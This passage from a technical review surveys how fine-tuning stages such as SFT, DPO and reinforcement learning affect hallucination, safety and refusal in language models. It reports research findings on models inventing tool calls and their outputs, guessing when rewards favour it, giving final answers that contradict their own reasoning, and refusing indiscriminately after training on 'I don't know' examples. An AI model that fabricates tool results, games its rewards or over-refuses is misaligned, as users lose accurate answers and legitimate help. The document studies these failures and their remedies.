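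One result shows that preference tuning can itself reduce safety. After SFT on the teacher's answers to requests involving violence, 95.6% of OLMo-3-7B's answers were safe. DPO on the teacher's pairs then lowered this to 63.1%, while KTO and ORPO kept it above 95%. Llama-3.1-8B stayed above 95% with DPO, so the drop depends on the model.

The order of two SFT stages also mattered. Llama-3.1-8B won 56.4% of comparisons on news when it was trained on news first and Reddit second, but only 35.2% with the order reversed. Training on news alone gave 54.9%. Karouzos and colleagues think the model lost some of its summarising skill because of the late switch to news. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will perform well even in the field it was trained on last.

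### Teaching new facts

SFT is riskier when its examples contain facts the model doesn't know. Gekhman and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) by varying the share of unfamiliar facts in the training questions. The model learned those facts much more slowly than it learned examples that matched its existing knowledge, and its tendency to hallucinate rose in proportion to how many of them it learned.

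Later work has looked at how this happens. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises a finding that after a model learns new facts, the answers it learned become more probable even in unrelated contexts. It also describes evidence that models respond to unfamiliar questions the same way they respond to unfamiliar examples in their fine-tuning data.

Kaplan and colleagues reproduced the original result and found ways to reduce the damage. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it already knew before training. Accuracy on those facts reached 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. Accuracy didn't fall when the training set contained only known facts, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause.

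Their theory treats the network as a memory that links a vector k for each subject to a vector u for its answer. A training step on a new fact changes the score of answer y to an old question by roughly

η × ⟨u_y, u_new − ū⟩ × ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

Here η is the learning rate, ū is the average answer vector under the model's current predictions, and the angle brackets are dot products. The last factor measures how similar the model's vectors for the two subjects are. In the paper's example, the model learns that Bergadena, an invented city, is in Greece. If this raises the score of "Greece" by 0.5 for Bergadena, it also raises it by 0.35 for a real city whose vector has an overlap of 0.7 with Bergadena's, and not at all for a city with no overlap. Enough such training updates can make the model place Milan in Greece.

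The measurements fit this account. Training on a million new facts about invented places with realistic names left accuracy on real places 39 points below its peak. When the invented places had random codes instead of names, accuracy dropped by at most 4 points.

The theory also predicts that a fact is easier to lose when its correct answer only narrowly leads the alternatives. Some of the gain in recall from preference tuning probably comes from moving a correct answer from second place to first, so later SFT might destroy those facts first. This is an inference that Kaplan and colleagues did not test on preference-tuned models.

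Their best remedy adds a penalty to the SFT loss:

L = L_SFT + λ × KL(earlier model ‖ current model)

The earlier model is a frozen snapshot from after the first epoch, and the KL term compares the two models' predictions for each token of the training text. With this penalty, accuracy on old facts fell by only about 2 points from its peak, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. If the developer doesn't need the new facts, training only the attention layers (which pass information between tokens) also preserves the old ones. Trained this way, the model learned the question format but almost none of the new facts, and kept 93% accuracy on the old ones.

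Both remedies also worked on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions whose answers contain facts only incidentally.

| Qwen2.5-1.5B on Alpaca | Preferred by the judge | Accuracy on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| SFT with the penalty | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| SFT of attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

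Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which often follows preference tuning, usually rewards guessing in the same way as the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticised. Answering "I don't know" earns no more reward than a wrong answer, and every training problem has a solution.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used reinforcement finetuning to train four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with an instruction to reply "I don't know" when unsure. Refusal rates on unanswerable questions fell sharply in all four. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate on one set of mathematics questions fell from 30% to 8%.

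They then replaced 10% of the training problems with versions that have no solution, where only a refusal earns the reward. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these versions, for example by deleting a key number from a solvable problem. In a manual check, about 87% of its rewritten problems were correct. The table shows results after standard training and after training with the altered problems.

| Model | Refusals, unanswerable mathematics | Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, MATH-500 | Accuracy, AMC 2023 |
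|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 70% → 70% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 72% → 72% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 43% → 40% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 70% → 70% | 57% → 47% |

The remedy clearly works on mathematics for the three larger models, though it modestly reduces their accuracy. The smallest model needed 30% altered problems before it learned to refuse. The factual results are less convincing because the study tested accuracy only on mathematics, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100% on the factual test.

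Reinforcement learning can also increase invented tool calls. *The Reasoning Trap* tested models on requests for information that they could get only with a tool, such as the current time in a village, but gave them no tools. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct invented a tool or its output in 34.8% of cases. After reinforcement learning on tool use, the figure was 41.4% if the model acted directly and 90.2% if it had to reason first. Training only on school mathematics, which involved no tools, also raised the rate.

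The paper attributes most of the increase to the reasoning step. But the model that reasoned also learned the training task much better, with a final reward of 0.45 against 0.28, so the two runs differ in more than the reasoning. Qwen3-8B, which can switch its reasoning on and off, invented tools in 5.4% of cases with reasoning on and 4.1% with it off.

DPO after the reinforcement learning reduced the invented calls but made the model substantially less useful. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes this as a trade-off with no known resolution. NVIDIA's results suggest the trade-off isn't inevitable, since DPO nearly eliminated invented calls in its model while accuracy rose.

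Studies disagree about how further training affects accuracy on factual questions. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with the models they were built from, or the nearest version available. Accuracy improved in all four models trained with both SFT on reasoning examples and reinforcement learning, but mostly fell in models trained with only one of the two.

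| Reasoning model | Training | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | SFT and reinforcement learning | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | SFT and reinforcement learning | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | Reinforcement learning only | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | SFT only | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |

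Some of the losses may have causes other than lost knowledge. Yao and colleagues found that models from the incomplete pipelines more often repeated the same faulty line of reasoning, and that models whose pipeline included only reinforcement learning sometimes gave a final answer that didn't match their own reasoning. The models also differ in developer and data, not just in the number of training stages.

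*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* found that DeepSeek-R1 hallucinated more than DeepSeek-V3 on three benchmarks, whereas Yao and colleagues found R1 more accurate on two others. The 2026 survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* treats the effect of the full pipeline as an open question.

Unlike these comparisons, Tülu 3 isolates the effect of further training on a preference-tuned model. RLVR after DPO further raised the number of confident errors, along with the number of confident correct answers. Developers could resolve much of the disagreement by publishing hallucination rates after each training stage, as *Jais 3* does for loops.

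### Repeated rounds of preference tuning

Further preference tuning keeps the rejected answers in the loss, but it can exaggerate unintended habits. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models an artificial trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone, then trained them repeatedly on their own outputs. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100.

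With SFT, the trait usually stayed the same or faded. It grew by 15 points or more in only 12 of the 270 runs that used free-form documents. In continued DPO, each round started from the latest model, with that model's answers as the chosen ones and the original model's answers as the rejected ones. Under this setup, the trait reliably grew, in some runs to an extreme.

When each round started again from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared. In continued DPO, each round used its own starting point as the reference model, so β limited how far the model could drift in one round but not in total. This is a likely reason for the growth.

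By the fourth round of one run with the mystical trait, the model's sentences had also become much shorter and its style had become repetitive, though it did not loop endlessly as degenerate text does. The judge still rated the text as fairly coherent, so a coherence score can miss growing repetition.

Roe and colleagues did not measure hallucination, and their rule that the newest output always wins is harsher than ordinary practice. The closest parallel in factual training would be a judge with a consistent bias, such as a preference for a confident tone. If each round rewards slightly more confidence than the last, the bias could accumulate in the same way. This risk should be lower with a fact checker that ignores tone.

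### Which remedies have evidence?

The simplest remedy is to run preference tuning last. This order seems to work for loops: DharmaOCR's models, which had SFT on the target documents first, looped less after DPO. The evidence on honesty is weaker. DPO widened the refusal gap after the HotpotQA training but narrowed it after the medical training, and both models lost some accuracy on their tasks. A final round of DPO can also overwrite what SFT taught, as OLMo-3-7B's loss of safety shows.

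Mixing preference pairs into the later training means that neither kind of training comes last. Fernando and colleagues compared this with sequential training on Llama-3-8B. One mixed version computed the SFT and DPO losses at every step, and another alternated at random between SFT and DPO steps. The table shows win rates against the answers in the preference dataset.

| Share of training given to DPO | Sequential | Both losses at every step | Alternating |
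|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 57.2% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 50% | 65.6% | 84.2% | 85.8% |
| 75% | 59.4% | 88.4% | 87.3% |

Scores on MMLU, a test made up of exam questions, stayed between 72% and 76% throughout, so the higher win rates didn't come with a loss of general knowledge. Computing both losses at every step took up to 58% more time, while alternating between them added little. The gap is large, although the paper's main text doesn't state which stage came last in the sequential runs. Win rates are also a poor measure of whether a model's answers are true.

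The choice of data to mix into later training matters as much as mixing itself. Adding unanswerable problems to reinforcement learning restored refusals, while the model still earned rewards for correct answers to solvable problems. But the "I don't know" examples in the HotpotQA training seem to have taught the model to refuse almost indiscriminately outside that task. Preference pairs can guard against this if the rejected response in some of them is an unnecessary refusal.

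Penalising drift has the best evidence on factual accuracy, because Kaplan and colleagues measured it directly. A developer could use the preference-tuned model as the frozen snapshot, which would restore the constraint on drift that SFT removes, but this version still needs testing. The penalty acts only on text in the training set, so it might protect answers that resemble the new examples better than it prevents loops on unusual prompts.

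Limiting changes to the parameters has worked less well. Kaplan and colleagues tried small adapters (LoRA), stronger weight decay and penalties on the distance between old and new weights. These left accuracy on old facts between 78% and 84%, compared with 91% for the penalty on predictions. Shi, Wang and colleagues saw honesty fall with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and LoRA made one of DharmaOCR's models loop more often. A small adapter trains fewer parameters but can still change the model's answers a great deal.

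Weight averaging is harder to judge. The developer takes a weighted average of the parameters before and after a training stage, hoping to keep most of the benefits of both versions. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites work in which averaging reduced the loss of general abilities caused by reinforcement learning from human feedback. That result concerns general forgetting, not hallucination or repetition. Shi, Wang and colleagues did measure refusals when they tested selective restoration, a related method, and the results were good.

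The remaining option is to build new preference pairs from the adapted model's own failures. Adaptation changes which errors a model makes, so the rejected answers in old pairs may be ones it would no longer give. Training against such answers is wasteful and risks the squeezing effect. DharmaOCR's results offer some support for this approach, since its pairs came largely from models that had already undergone SFT on the target documents. A proper comparison would train the same adapted model on either its old pairs or an equal number of new ones, then count its errors.
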